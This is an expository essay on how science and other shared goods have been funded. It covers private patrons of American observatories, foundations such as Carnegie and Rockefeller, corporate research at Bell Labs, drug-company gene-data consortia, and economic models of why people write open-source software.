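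The Carnegie Institution's endowment was as large as Harvard's, according to Carnegie Science, the institution's current name, and it soon received 1,042 applications in 33 fields. The trustees set up 18 advisory committees to help them choose, and the institution later funded projects by eight of the committee members. At first it gave grants to outside researchers as well as running its own laboratories, but under Robert Woodward, its president from 1904 to 1920, it put more and more of its money into its own departments, which numbered ten by the end of its first decade.

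A steady income suited slow work. The Dudley Observatory in Albany, which became a Carnegie department in 1906, was compiling a catalogue of star positions. The work was so laborious that the volumes came out only in the 1930s, and few individual donors would have stayed interested for that long. But the institution still needed money from its founder. When Carnegie visited Mount Wilson in 1910, Hale talked to him about the money needed to mount and house the 100-inch mirror and pay the staff who would use it. Carnegie then gave the institution another $10 million.

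The Rockefeller Foundation preferred to support people who already had laboratories. Warren Weaver, a mathematician on its staff, created its biology programme to give the subject the rigour of mathematics and physics. He introduced the term "molecular biology" in the foundation's 1938 annual report. Until the Second World War, the foundation was the field's leading funder in the United States and England, according to CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a history from an American science policy centre. Historians still argue over how much credit the foundation deserves, and some fault it for dropping promising lines of research.

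A grant programme can spread its risk across many laboratories and change direction quickly. This flexibility makes funding less secure for researchers, because the foundation has no building of its own to keep open and can withdraw at any time. An endowed institute is much harder to redirect. Carnegie's trustees could not easily have closed an observatory just after spending more than a million dollars on it.

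### Dimes for polio research

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis raised its money from millions of people. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio. Its appeals began by asking Americans to mail dimes to the White House and became known as the March of Dimes. Much of the money paid for patient care, and some went to research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine.

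The 1954 trial of Salk's vaccine created demand for a shared supply of cells. To find out whether the vaccine worked, laboratories had to test whether blood from vaccinated children could protect living cells from the virus, which required enormous numbers of cells. HeLa cells were suitable because they multiply indefinitely outside the body. They came from a tumour sample that doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took from a patient, Henrietta Lacks, in 1951 without asking her whether they could use it for research.

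The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis paid the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, to grow HeLa cells and ship them to laboratories around the country. Russell Brown and James Henderson ran the work there from 1953 to 1955, and at its peak their staff could ship about 20,000 tubes a week. A tube of cells is a rival good, but any laboratory that receives one can grow more, so the cell line itself is nearly non-rival. The laboratories had lacked a supplier that could produce clean cells every week and deliver them alive.

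The foundation paid for upkeep, which donors to science rarely did. It did so because it needed the cells to evaluate its own vaccine. Production at Tuskegee ended in 1955, after the trial.

### What the donors wanted

Hale and Harper persuaded Yerkes to pay for a great telescope by pointing out that Lick had already given the country one and that his could be greater. A donor who cares only about the total supply of a shared good should give less when somebody else gives more, but Lick's gift became a reason for Yerkes to give. A larger telescope reveals fainter objects, so the second gift was not wasted, but an appeal to rivalry works only on a donor who wants something from the gift for himself.

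The strongest private benefits to donors were probably reputation and a lasting memorial. Joseph Henry, head of the Smithsonian Institution, predicted in an 1874 letter that self-made millionaires would found research institutions to perpetuate their names (quoted in a book extract on the bookseller's site Biblio). Lick considered building himself a pyramid in San Francisco until astronomers' friends dissuaded him, and he is buried under his telescope. Yerkes had a bad reputation in Chicago for his business methods. The Space Review lists repairing a tarnished reputation among the possible motives of such donors, along with personal interest.

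Local pride similarly motivated the subscribers in Cincinnati. MacDonald treats all this as signalling, in which an expensive and difficult achievement gives outsiders believable evidence of what a person, a city or a country can do. Belief in the work also motivated donors. Hale's family spent its own money before any foundation contributed. Carnegie wrote that he wanted to end America's "National Poverty in Science", although he also put his name on the institution meant to do it.

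These motives fit the theory of warm glow and suggest that donors will fund things that can carry their name. The history supports this fairly clearly. Casey Dreier of The Planetary Society says that wealthy patrons rarely funded an observatory's scientific work once it was built. The Space Review notes that towns, too, often cared more about putting up the building than paying the astronomers. Both accounts rest on MacDonald's book, so they count as one piece of evidence. Carnegie is the major exception, and his example may offer a solution, because an endowment that bears the donor's name lets the money for upkeep serve as a memorial too.

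People who sent a dime to the March of Dimes did not get their names on a building, and a single dime made no noticeable difference to polio research. Social pressure, sympathy and parents' fear for their own children are more likely explanations for why they gave. However, all of this evidence comes from gifts that people made. Historians know much less about the millionaires who heard a similar appeal and gave nothing.

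### What private money left undone

Private patrons were common in astronomy but rare in other sciences. The federal government already paid for a good deal of work in agriculture, geology and technical standards, which had obvious practical uses, but it spent very little on medicine. CSPO compares more than $1 million of Rockefeller money for medical research in 1902 with the $50,000 that the federal government appropriated in 1904 for the Hygienic Laboratory, the forerunner of the National Institutes of Health. Basic research that neither helped farmers nor attracted a wealthy donor depended on whatever money the universities could spare.

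Even in astronomy, money depended on who could win over a patron. When the Carnegie Institution opened, Hale asked it to fund his 60-inch telescope, Lewis Boss of the Dudley Observatory wanted a new observatory in the southern hemisphere, and Campbell hoped for another telescope at Lick. According to Lankford and Slavings, Boss offered to support Campbell only if Campbell helped him block Hale. Hale won, Boss got long-term support for Dudley but no permanent southern observatory, and Campbell got nothing. Hale's plan may well have been the best of the three, but political skill also helped decide the outcome.

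Private giving was also irregular. MacDonald puts private spending on American observatories in the 1870s at $1.8 billion in modern terms. Lick's gift made up most of that if MacDonald counts it in that decade, as seems likely. Chance also affected private funding for biology much later. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute had limited funds until a Delaware court divided Hughes's estate in the mid-1980s, and by 2010 it was spending $738 million a year on research.

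An endowment protects researchers from a donor's changes of mind but exposes them to financial markets. The Carnegie Institution's first $10 million was entirely in one steel company's bonds, so its income depended on how well the steel industry did.

Most astronomers could not use the best telescopes. *The Contentious Role of a National Observatory* (McCray 2003) explains that staff at Lick, Mount Wilson and Palomar had most of the observing time there, with some nights for visitors. Telescope time was therefore a club good, although the discoveries became public goods once the astronomers published them. Jesse Greenstein, who ran astronomy at Caltech, defended this arrangement as "the benevolent dictatorship of the elite". He thought that the best observers would do most with the best instruments. This view is reasonable if only the best result counts, but it assumes that the best observers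 already have jobs at the observatories that have those instruments.

Running costs remain the most persistent gap in funding. Between 2002 and 2010, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and other donors gave more than $60 million for an array of radio telescopes in California to search for signals from other civilisations. Operations relied on grants from the National Science Foundation and on state money for a university laboratory, both of which were cut around 2008. Allen gave more, but Murray (2012), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, reports that the operators could not raise enough elsewhere and shut the array down in April 2011. It restarted that December after a public appeal and with some money from the US Air Force.

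### After federal money arrived

After 1945 the federal government became the main funder of American university science. According to Alcalde's *From Marfa to Mauritania*, the National Science Foundation, founded in 1950, soon had more money to offer than the states, donors and student fees that university science had relied on. The private share of funding was therefore bound to fall, but that alone does not show that federal money crowded out private giving, which would mean that donors gave less than they otherwise would have.

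Foundations cut back their support for science because they believed the federal government was better placed to provide it, according to Robert Conn, then president of the Kavli Foundation, in the National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020). The Rockefeller Foundation is the clearest case. In 1951 Warren Weaver drew up a plan to move the foundation's money out of molecular biology because federal grants had taken over the field, a change he had opposed. The foundation continued to fund other fields, and Weaver turned to its agricultural work in Latin America. Federal money had crowded Rockefeller money out of molecular biology, but had not necessarily reduced the foundation's total giving.

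McCray (2004) points out in *National Observatories* that optical astronomers' private patrons remained generous after the war, unlike those in many other sciences. Public money sometimes changed where the gifts went. In the 1960s the Carnegie Institution hoped that the Ford Foundation would pay for a copy of the Palomar telescope in the southern hemisphere. Ford instead gave $5 million, which NSF matched, for a telescope in Chile that belonged to the new national observatory. Any astronomer could apply for time there, as at its sister site on Kitt Peak in Arizona, and referees chose among the proposals.

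Statistical studies of recent decades mostly find that federal research money attracts money from other sources. Margaret Blume-Kohout, Krishna Kumar and Neeraj Sood estimated in 2009 that an extra federal dollar for life sciences at an American university led to another 33 cents from non-federal sources. The effect was larger at lower-ranked universities, which suggests that other funders took a federal grant as a sign of quality. Lauren Lanahan, Alexandra Graddy-Reed and Maryann Feldman found in 2016 that funding from non-profit organisations rose by about 0.4% when federal funding of a university's research in a field rose by 1%.

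In 2007, David Koch gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 million, half for a cancer research building and half for research projects. The scientists who were to work there already held more than 100 grants, most of them federal. Koch could pay for a new kind of laboratory, with biologists and engineers in the same building, because the government was paying for much of the research inside it.

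The statistical results are consistent with the story of Rockefeller's withdrawal. The studies compare universities and fields in a period when federal funding was already large. They can show that a grant to one university draws donors there, but not whether those donors would have given to another university instead, or how much foundations would have spent on science if the government had never funded it. Murray called the question notoriously hard and found that scholars had not mapped even the broad relationship between government and philanthropic money. Much of the older literature on crowding out in research concerns companies, whose motives differ from those of donors.

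### How large is science philanthropy now?

Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2023), in *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership*, put philanthropic funding of basic and applied research at American universities and non-profit institutes at $21.5 billion in 2021, about 42% of the $51 billion the federal government gave the same institutions. Nationwide, the federal government spent $92 billion on basic and applied research and business spent $127 billion, so philanthropy provided about 9% of the three combined.

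Conn and colleagues acknowledge that the $21.5 billion rests partly on educated guesses, because universities do not publish all the necessary data. Conn had spent years running a science foundation. The total includes income from endowments, some of them given by people who died long ago. Some of the total is also indirectly public money, because donors today can deduct their gifts from tax. Carnegie could not, since the United States had no income tax when he founded his institution.

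Dreier said in September 2026 that NASA's science programme faced a proposed cut of nearly half, and that American officials had been looking for philanthropists to make up some of the difference. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has come forward to fund a possible space telescope. Dreier welcomed this but did not expect private money to replace what NASA does.

The optimists' best argument comes from MacDonald's history. For more than a century the United States had almost no federal funding for observatories, yet its astronomers ended up with the best telescopes in the world. Private donors built up the whole field rather than just filling gaps left by government, and through the Carnegie Institution they paid for its upkeep too. If Congress had never created NSF, richer donors might have done the same for other sciences. Rockefeller's retreat from molecular biology suggests that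 at least some private money left because public money had arrived.

The other reading, which explains more of the record, is that philanthropy sustained a small and uneven science. Lankford and Slavings call astronomy the biggest of the sciences in an age of little science. It also suited donors unusually well, because a telescope is visible, can bear a name and can be the largest in the world. Few other fields could offer donors anything similar. Even Lick's observatory, the most famous private gift, needed a state university to keep it open. To replace federal support for research at universities and non-profit institutes today, philanthropy would have to grow to more than three times its present size, and the new donors would have to be as willing to fund salaries and repairs as buildings.

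## Why have companies paid for research that rivals could use?

In 2021 American businesses spent more on basic and applied research than the federal government and philanthropy combined. Most of that money went to problems close to the companies' products. But some paid for basic research, which is done to understand something without a particular application in mind, and companies published many of the results where competitors could read them for free.

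Around 1960, two economists connected with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explained why companies should be reluctant to pay for research that rivals could use. Richard Nelson made the argument in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), and Kenneth Arrow set it out more fully in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962).

### Why companies should spend too little

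Arrow treats research as the production of information, and he gives several reasons why a market will produce too little of it.

Research is risky because nobody can predict its results from the money and effort put in. A company can't buy insurance against failure, since a firm that got paid for failing would have less reason to try to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

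Research results also leak to rivals. If a company sells information, the customer can copy it and resell it at almost no cost, in competition with the company. If the company instead keeps the information to itself and uses it in a product, rivals can learn part of it from the product, and employees take more with them when they change jobs.

Information is hard to sell even when it doesn't leak, because a buyer can't judge what it is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to pay for it.

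Patents solve only part of the problem. If a laboratory discovers that a certain metal resists high heat, a patent might let it charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But the discovery may also lead another inventor to test related metals. To be paid in full, the laboratory would need a share of whatever that inventor finds, and of whatever others build on those findings. No workable patent system could trace all of this influence. When patents do work, the fees deter some users, as any price on a non-rival good does.

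Arrow concluded that companies will invest too little in research, especially basic research. The results of basic research are useful mainly as an input to other research, and that use is the hardest to charge for.

Nelson also took the fact that companies do any basic research as a sign that there is too little of it. A company keeps spending on research until the last dollar brings it one dollar of profit. If society gains more from that dollar than the company does, another dollar would be worth spending, provided public laboratories can do the work as cheaply. Nelson did not consider this argument conclusive, because basic research is not a uniform product whose cost can be compared across laboratories.

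Arrow thought that governments or other bodies that don't need to make a profit would have to pay for basic research. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, still agreed with most of his own original argument, but had come to think that market failure explains little about the institutions that do the research. It also doesn't explain why companies spend anything on basic research, only why they spend too little.

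### What a company gains from its own research

Nelson argued in 1959 that a company with many different products has a better chance of using an unexpected result. His example was the chemical company Du Pont, where Wallace Carothers's research on long-chain molecules led to nylon. Du Pont let him do this research with no practical aim because a company of its kind could probably use any new chemistry.

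*Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (Rosenberg, 2009) first appeared in 1990, when the federal government was paying for about two-thirds of American basic research. According to AcaWiki's summary, it gives several reasons why companies paid for some of the rest. Established companies can wait a long time for a return. Some want to show a government buyer that they are competent. Others need to take part in a research community to keep up with it. And some basic discoveries are accidents. Karl Jansky, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, detected radio waves from the Milky Way in the early 1930s while looking for sources of static that might disturb radio telephone calls. His discovery founded radio astronomy, but AT&T could not have charged astronomers for it.

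Cohen and Levinthal (1990) developed the idea of keeping up into a theory in *Absorptive Capacity*. They argued that a company can use outside knowledge only if its staff already know a good deal about the subject, whereas Nelson and Arrow had assumed that rivals can use published results at little cost. A company with no polymer chemists, for example, will get little from a rival's paper on polymers. Cohen and Levinthal called the ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge "absorptive capacity", and argued that companies build it largely by doing research themselves, so research benefits the company that does it even if every result leaks.

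When results leak easily, a company gains less from its own discoveries, as Arrow argued, but it also has more to learn from competitors, which is a reason to do more research. Which effect is stronger depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to learn and on how much a company loses when its rivals improve.

Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory on 1,719 business units of 318 American companies, using spending data for 1975 to 1977 and a survey of research managers. They expected companies to find basic science harder to absorb than applied science, because it is not tailored to their needs. They therefore predicted that companies would respond to useful basic science by spending more on their own research and development (R&D). As predicted, R&D took a larger share of sales where managers rated basic sciences as more relevant to their industry, but the relevance of applied sciences had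 no such effect. In chemicals and electrical equipment, two of the four industry groups they could examine separately, companies spent more on R&D where results leaked more easily.

This is fairly good evidence that learning affects R&D budgets. It is weaker evidence about basic research, because the spending figures cover all R&D, most of which is development. Cohen and Levinthal also could not directly measure how hard the knowledge was to learn.

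The theory also fits the early history poorly. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues point out in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that corporate research took off in the 1920s, when American universities were behind the world's best. Companies then can't have been doing research mainly to absorb American universities' work, though they might have wanted to absorb German chemistry.

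Absorptive capacity also doesn't explain why companies publish, because a company could learn from everyone else's papers and keep its own results secret. Companies probably publish partly because their scientists want to. Scott Stern compared job offers to young biologists and found in 2004 that companies that let their researchers publish offered lower pay. Permission to publish works like part of the salary, and the company loses little by granting it if rivals can't do much with the results.

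### Bell Labs

Bell Labs was the most famous corporate laboratory of the twentieth century. By 2009, 13 of its scientists had shared in seven Nobel Prizes for work they did there, according to Physics Today's *Nobel prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* (2009). AT&T and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, owned the laboratory. After the Second World War, AT&T ran more than four-fifths of the telephones in the United States.

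AT&T's local telephone companies sent it a small percentage of their revenue, and AT&T spent part of this money on research. Western Electric paid to develop the equipment it made. Regulators set telephone charges to cover the companies' approved costs and a return on their capital, and they generally accepted the payments to AT&T as a cost. In effect, American telephone users paid for Bell Labs through their bills, mostly without knowing it.

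Arrow's theory is ambiguous about such a company. He showed that a monopolist usually has less reason to invent than an inventor in a competitive industry, because it makes good profits even without the invention. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of a product at price P, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from 60 to 50. In a competitive industry the price is 60 and firms sell 40 units, so an inventor can charge them a royalty of 10 a unit and earn 400. A monopolist was already charging 80 and making a profit of 400. With the invention it charges 75 and makes 625, so it gains only 225.

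But Arrow acknowledged that a monopolist may be able to keep more of the benefit of its research. AT&T was in this position because a better amplifier or cable improved a network that was mostly its own, and few rivals could use the same discovery against it. It was the large member of what Olson called a "privileged" group, a member whose own gain justifies paying the whole cost.

Bell Labs gave its scientists less freedom than its reputation suggests. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, an exchange of letters in Physics Today, describes how Mervin Kelly, the lab's president, let good scientists choose their own research as long as it might help AT&T's communications business. The transistor came out of this arrangement. Nelson, who studied the transistor's history, writes that William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way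 they had predicted. Shockley then worked out a better theory of semiconductors, for which he won a Nobel Prize. Nelson concluded from this case that much basic research starts from a practical puzzle.

The monopoly also delayed the use of new inventions. In the same exchange, Butler (2010), a historian of Western Electric, writes that AT&T often waited to introduce its laboratory's inventions. A company with competitors could not have risked spreading out their use, as AT&T did, to earn an adequate return on them.

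The government made Bell Labs' patents free to use. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment and asked the court to separate Western Electric from it. By 1952 AT&T was already licensing the transistor, but it charged companies an advance of $25,000. The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both accepted. The decree let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license all its existing patents, nearly 8,000, without royalties and future ones on reasonable terms. AT&T also had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications, which is partly why it later licensed its Unix operating system to universities so cheaply.

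Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on closely matched patents from other companies, and found that the decree increased follow-on invention by 17%. Most of the increase came from young and small companies. In the 2020 version of the study, they reported that the effect lasted but appeared only outside telecommunications. AT&T still controlled the telecommunications market, and free patents were of little use to a company that could not sell telephone equipment to AT&T.

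The 17% figure supports Arrow's claim that charging for information reduces its use. It doesn't show whether such orders are good policy overall, because AT&T had already done the research when the court made the patents free, and a company that expected to lose its patents might do less research.

On the scale of state involvement, Bell Labs belongs mainly at the third level, legal monopoly, because regulation let AT&T collect the money from its customers. Its military contract work belongs at the second level. The decree doesn't fit on the scale, because the state turned private property into something close to a public good without paying for anything.

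After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, the company faced competition and, in Butler's view, could no longer justify paying for basic research at Bell Labs. By 2009, the laboratory had largely given up basic physics.

### Two cases of buying a resource to keep it open

In the early 1990s several companies were racing to identify human genes by reading short fragments of the genes active in a tissue. A fragment of a few hundred letters is usually enough to identify a gene, even if nobody knows what the gene does. In 1993 the drug company SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for a stake in one of these companies, Human Genome Sciences, and for privileged access to its data. Other drug companies faced having to pay a rival's partner for information they all needed.

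Patents made this threat more serious. In 1959 Nelson had assumed that nobody could patent a fact of nature, and he later admitted that he had been wrong. American courts had held since the early twentieth century that a purified natural substance, in that case adrenaline, could count as man-made. Patent lawyers applied the same reasoning to isolated genes. Nelson thought that patents of this kind could do particular harm, because a gene is mostly an input to further research and the patent's owner can decide who gets to do it. (The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that isolating natural DNA does not make it patentable.)

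In 1994 Merck, one of SmithKline's largest competitors, decided to pay for a public collection of gene fragments, the Merck Gene Index. No other company paid. Washington University in St. Louis did the sequencing and put the data straight into a public database, and Merck got access no earlier than anyone else. The first release, in February 1995, contained about 15,000 sequences, and by 1996 the team had reported about 280,000. The project probably cost Merck millions of dollars, a small sum for a company that spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

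Publication worked as a defence because a patent office should reject a claim to something that is already public. The protection was incomplete, since another company could still find the complete gene, work out its function and apply for a patent on that.

The SNP Consortium used the same strategy with more members. SNPs are places in human DNA where people commonly differ by a single letter. Researchers use them as markers to find genes that affect disease or the response to a drug, and by the late 1990s several companies planned to sell catalogues of them. In April 1999 ten large drug companies, among them Pfizer, Novartis, Bayer and Glaxo Wellcome, joined with the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, to make a free catalogue. Merck was not among the founders. Each company paid about $3 million and the trust about $14 million, for a total of roughly $45 million. Technology companies,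 including IBM and Motorola, joined later.

The consortium's release rules were more elaborate than Merck's. The consortium filed patent applications on the SNPs as its laboratories found them, to have a dated record in case somebody else later claimed to have found them first. It did not intend to enforce any patents. Once its laboratories had mapped the SNPs, it released them to everyone at the same time, members included. It had planned to find 300,000 SNPs in two years. In February 2001, the consortium and the publicly funded Human Genome Project published a joint map of 1.42 million.

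Drug companies that did not join got the same map for free, so free riding was possible here too. A fixed list of members and an agreed sum from each probably helped, because each company could see that the others were paying. Members also had a commercial reason to join, since contributing $3 million to a free catalogue may well have cost less than years of subscriptions to a private one.

The state contributed to both projects. A US government laboratory sorted and distributed the gene copies that Merck's project used, and the Human Genome Project supplied much of the 2001 map. The companies paid to create the data, but taxpayers covered almost all the cost of keeping it available, because the sequences and SNPs went into databases that the US National Institutes of Health maintained.

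### The decline of corporate science

Large American companies have moved away from research since about 1980. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found in 2018 that company scientists in a range of industries published less over time, and that investors came to value a company's scientific work less but its patents as much as before. The American Economic Association's *The risk of research* reports that only about a fifth of business R&D spending in 2018 went to research, and the rest to development.

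In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (2020), Arora, Belenzon and Sheer tested whether rivals' use of a company's science affects how much research the company does. They collected 800,000 scientific publications by listed American companies from 1980 to 2015. Patents often cite the scientific papers they draw on, so the economists could count how often a company's own patents and its rivals' patents cited its papers. Companies produced more research when they used it in their own inventions, and less when rivals used it. Both kinds of citation became more common over the period, but rivals' citations grew faster.

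This is close to a direct test of Arrow's claim that companies do less research when the results leak, and it supports him. It also shows why they don't stop altogether. *Back to Basics*, an earlier study of 4,736 companies by the same three economists, found that companies that built on their own science invested more in it. Cohen and Levinthal's theory fits these results less well, since it suggests that leaks can encourage research. Both could be true, because a company may learn from its rivals' papers and still lose when rivals learn from its own.

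Publication counts are an imperfect measure of corporate research, because a company that publishes less may be doing the same research and keeping it secret. The 2018 study attributed the long decline to narrower product ranges and globalisation rather than to a change in publishing habits, which makes secrecy a less likely explanation. The distinction hardly matters for shared research, since outsiders lose access to the results either way.

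Another possible cause is that universities took over the research. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, describe a growing division of labour over the past three decades, in which universities do research and large companies do development. If companies started laboratories in the 1920s because universities were weak, they may have cut back those laboratories once taxpayers' money had strengthened universities. That would resemble the Rockefeller Foundation's retreat from molecular biology. But university research is an imperfect substitute, because it often doesn't come in a form that companies can readily use.

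### When a company will pay

These cases suggest that a company will pay for research that others can use if its own gain, minus what it loses when rivals use the results, is greater than the cost. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would raise the company's profits by $14 million, but rivals' use of the results would reduce those profits by $6 million. The remaining gain of $8 million is less than the cost, so the company doesn't pay.

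If the company has a large market share and almost no rivals, the $6 million loss disappears and the project is worth doing. AT&T was in this position until 1984. Its market power also let it delay using the research it had paid for, so research funded this way may reach the public late.

A company will also pay for a shared good that adds value to the product it earns its money from. Drug companies sold medicines, so free gene data made their work cheaper without giving away anything they sold. Human Genome Sciences sold the data itself, so it had no such reason to pay. Companies that pay open-source developers are often in a similar position to the drug companies. The decision depends on the difference between the company's gain and its rivals' gain, and Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's results suggest that companies respond to both gains.

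A company gains more by paying for a shared resource if someone else might otherwise own it. If the company in the example would otherwise owe a competitor $5 million in licence fees, the project is worth $13 million to it, so it pays. This partly solves the free-rider problem, because a company that refuses to contribute can no longer count on getting the resource for free. But companies have this reason to pay only while the threat lasts. Once the genetic data were public, nobody could make them private again, and the companies had little reason to pay for the databases that held them.

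## Who writes open-source software, and what do they gain?

Merck and the SNP Consortium funded freely available data so that no rival could own it. Companies support open-source software for similar reasons, but students, hobbyists and academics also write much of it. The licence determines how much they all give away.

### What an open licence permits

Programmers write source code, which people can read and change. A computer then translates it into a binary, which runs but is very hard to alter. Most companies that sell software sell only the binary. Schwarz and Takhteyev (2009), in *Half a Century of Public Software Institutions*, explain that this makes it fairly easy to exclude people who haven't paid, because an illegal copy of a binary is identical to the original and a court can see that. But someone who has the source code can work parts of it into another product in ways that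 are hard to prove, so Schwarz and Takhteyev treat source code as roughly non-excludable once the owner has sold it to anybody.

An open licence lets anyone use, change and share the code, so the owner also gives up most of the legal right to exclude others. Permissive licences, such as the one the University of California at Berkeley wrote for its version of Unix, require little more than credit to the authors, so a company may put the code into a product whose own source it keeps secret. The stricter GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes a changed version to release it under the same terms. Richard Stallman, the programmer who devised the GPL, told O'Mahony for *Guarding the Commons* (2003) that he feared somebody would make an improved closed version of his free software and draw the users away.

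His fear shows why open-source code is not quite a pure public good. Copying takes nothing from other users today, but a company that captures a project can deprive them of later improvements. O'Mahony studied six large projects run by their contributors and found that five used the GPL. They also protected their trademarks and set up non-profit bodies to hold their assets. For example, anybody may copy and change Linux, the free operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991, but its trademark restricts who may call the result Linux. All of these protections rely on courts that enforce copyright and trademarks, so the state is still involved, though only at the bottom of the scale.

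### Johnson's model

In *Open Source Software*, Johnson (2002) treats open-source code as a public good that its users supply themselves. Several people want a program that doesn't exist yet. Any of them could write it, and if one does, everyone gets it. Each person has her own cost c of writing the program and her own value v from having it.

Let π be the probability that somebody else writes it. A person who writes the program herself gets v − c, and a person who waits gets πv on average. As Agrawal (2006), in *If Open Source Code Is a Public Good, Why Does Private Provision*, puts the rule, she writes it if

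v − c > πv, which is the same as v(1 − π) > c

This is the volunteer's dilemma with one change, that people are no longer alike, and the change matters a good deal.

Suppose the program takes anyone 10 hours to write and would save each user somewhere between 0 and 40 hours. Most users are near the bottom of that range. The chance that a user would save less than v hours is √(v/40), so half of them would save less than 10. Users know their own savings but not other people's. In equilibrium a user writes the program only if it would save her more than some cutoff, v\*. For a user exactly at the cutoff, writing and waiting are equally good. She gains from writing only if all n − 1 others are below the cutoff, so

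v\* × (v\*/40)^((n−1)/2) = 10

| Users | Cutoff (hours saved) | Share of users who write it | Average number of writers | Chance that nobody writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 15.9 | 37% | 0.7 | 40% |
| 10 | 31.1 | 12% | 1.2 | 28% |
| 100 | 38.9 | 1.4% | 1.4 | 25% |

As the group grows, each user becomes much less likely to write the program, but the chance that someone writes it rises. Larger groups fail more often in the volunteer's dilemma with identical people, but less often here because, as Oliver and Marwell argued, a large group is more likely to contain someone who badly wants the good.

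The risk that nobody writes the program never falls below 25%, however. If it did, even a user who would save 40 hours would rather wait, because writing the program takes 10 hours and would raise that user's expected saving by less than 10 (40 × 0.25). With 100 users, the program would save about 1,300 hours in all, yet one time in four nobody spends the 10 hours to write it. The numbers are made up, but the pattern is Johnson's. *Open Source Software* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2006) reports his findings that adding programmers usually makes success more likely, that the number who write code levels off, and that the group does less than would be best for it.

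About 50 of the 100 users would save more than the 10 hours it takes to write the program, and if they all wrote it, they would do the same job 50 times. Agrawal points out that free riding prevents most of this waste, because users wait for someone else to write the program. If one person announced that she had started, that would prevent the waste too, and would also remove the risk that nobody starts. Johnson's model assumes that programmers cannot make such announcements. A 2002 survey gives this assumption some support, since about two-thirds of open-source developers had regular contact with fewer than five others. Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, show that the work may not fall to the person who could do it with the least effort, because a group can come to depend on someone else who has proved reliable.

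Splitting a program into parts can get it written when nobody would write the whole thing alone. Suppose a tool is worth 16 hours of work to Ann and the same to Ben. Ann could write the part that loads data in 5 hours but would need 20 for the part that draws charts, while Ben would need 20 for the first and 5 for the second. Neither will spend 25 hours on the whole tool, but if they divide it, each gets the tool for 5 hours of work. However, any part may go unwritten if nobody wants to write it. Johnson finds that a modular structure's ability to increase development depends on whether the number of developers exceeds a critical size.

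### Why dull programs stay unwritten

In the model, only the people who can write a program decide whether it gets written, and they consider only their own use of it. A tool that saved ten thousand accountants a day's work each would be valuable, but if no programmer keeps accounts, v is zero for everyone able to write it. Johnson expected open source to produce more tools for programmers than applications for everyone else. Early evidence is consistent with this. Maurer and Scotchmer cite a count of projects on SourceForge, then the main website for hosting open-source code, in which two-thirds were programming languages, system software, internet and multimedia tools, or scientific software.

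The same logic applies within a project. A programmer who has just written a feature knows how it works, so she has almost no use for its documentation, but a newcomer needs it badly. When Joachim Henkel and Mark Tins surveyed developers who put Linux into devices such as phones and DVD players, poor documentation was the obstacle named most often, by 57.5%. Usability testing and keeping new versions compatible with old ones also benefit other users more than the programmer who would do the work.

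Games are an exception, since nobody needs one for work, yet they made up about a tenth of SourceForge's projects. Presumably people write them because they enjoy it. Johnson's model can accommodate this if enjoyment lowers c, but then it explains little without an account of what programmers enjoy.

### Why publish the code?

Johnson assumes that a program becomes public once somebody has written it. But a programmer could keep it to herself, and publishing it takes a little effort.

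*Open Source Software* (Bessen, 2002) argues that firms can save work by publishing their changes to a program. Users of a complicated program want different combinations of features, and a seller cannot test them all, since 100 optional features allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. So users with unusual needs change the code themselves. In a survey of firms that ran Apache, a free program for delivering web pages, over 19% had modified its security code and another 33% had installed extra security modules written by outsiders. A firm that keeps its change private must add it again to every new version of Apache, but if the project accepts the change, other people maintain it. During Apache's first three years, 388 developers contributed 6,092 feature enhancements.

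Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh built a more general account on private benefits of this kind, the "private-collective" model of innovation. In this model, people use their own resources to produce a public good. They still gain more than free riders because they learn from writing the code and write it to fit their own needs, while free riders get only the finished code. These benefits are Olson's selective incentives, except that nobody has to organise them because they come from doing the work.

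Learning seems to matter to contributors. In the 2002 survey by Rishab Ghosh and colleagues, 70.5% said they took part to learn new skills. Roughly a fifth of contributors in the early surveys were students. But the private-collective model is better at explaining why people contribute than what they leave undone. A programmer learns a lot from fixing her first bug in an unfamiliar library and probably much less from fixing her two-hundredth.

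### Contributions as career signals

Lerner and Tirole, in *Economic Perspectives on Open Source*, doubted that altruism could explain open source, because many of the beneficiaries are large companies and programmers have no obvious reason to be kinder than people in other industries. They weighed what a programmer gives up, mainly time she could have spent on other work, against her immediate and delayed benefits. One delayed benefit is a better job, since outsiders can read an open project's code and see who wrote which part, which they usually can't do with closed code.

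The best evidence comes from Apache, whose contributors can rise through a series of ranks. Il-Horn Hann and colleagues found that each promotion above the lowest rank was associated with a salary 13% to 29% higher. The one rank open to people who only reported faults had no measurable effect on pay. This fits the theory well and also explains why dull tasks, which employers hardly notice, attract few volunteers. O'Mahony cautions that people who rise in a project may be more skilled and experienced anyway and would have earned more without the rank.

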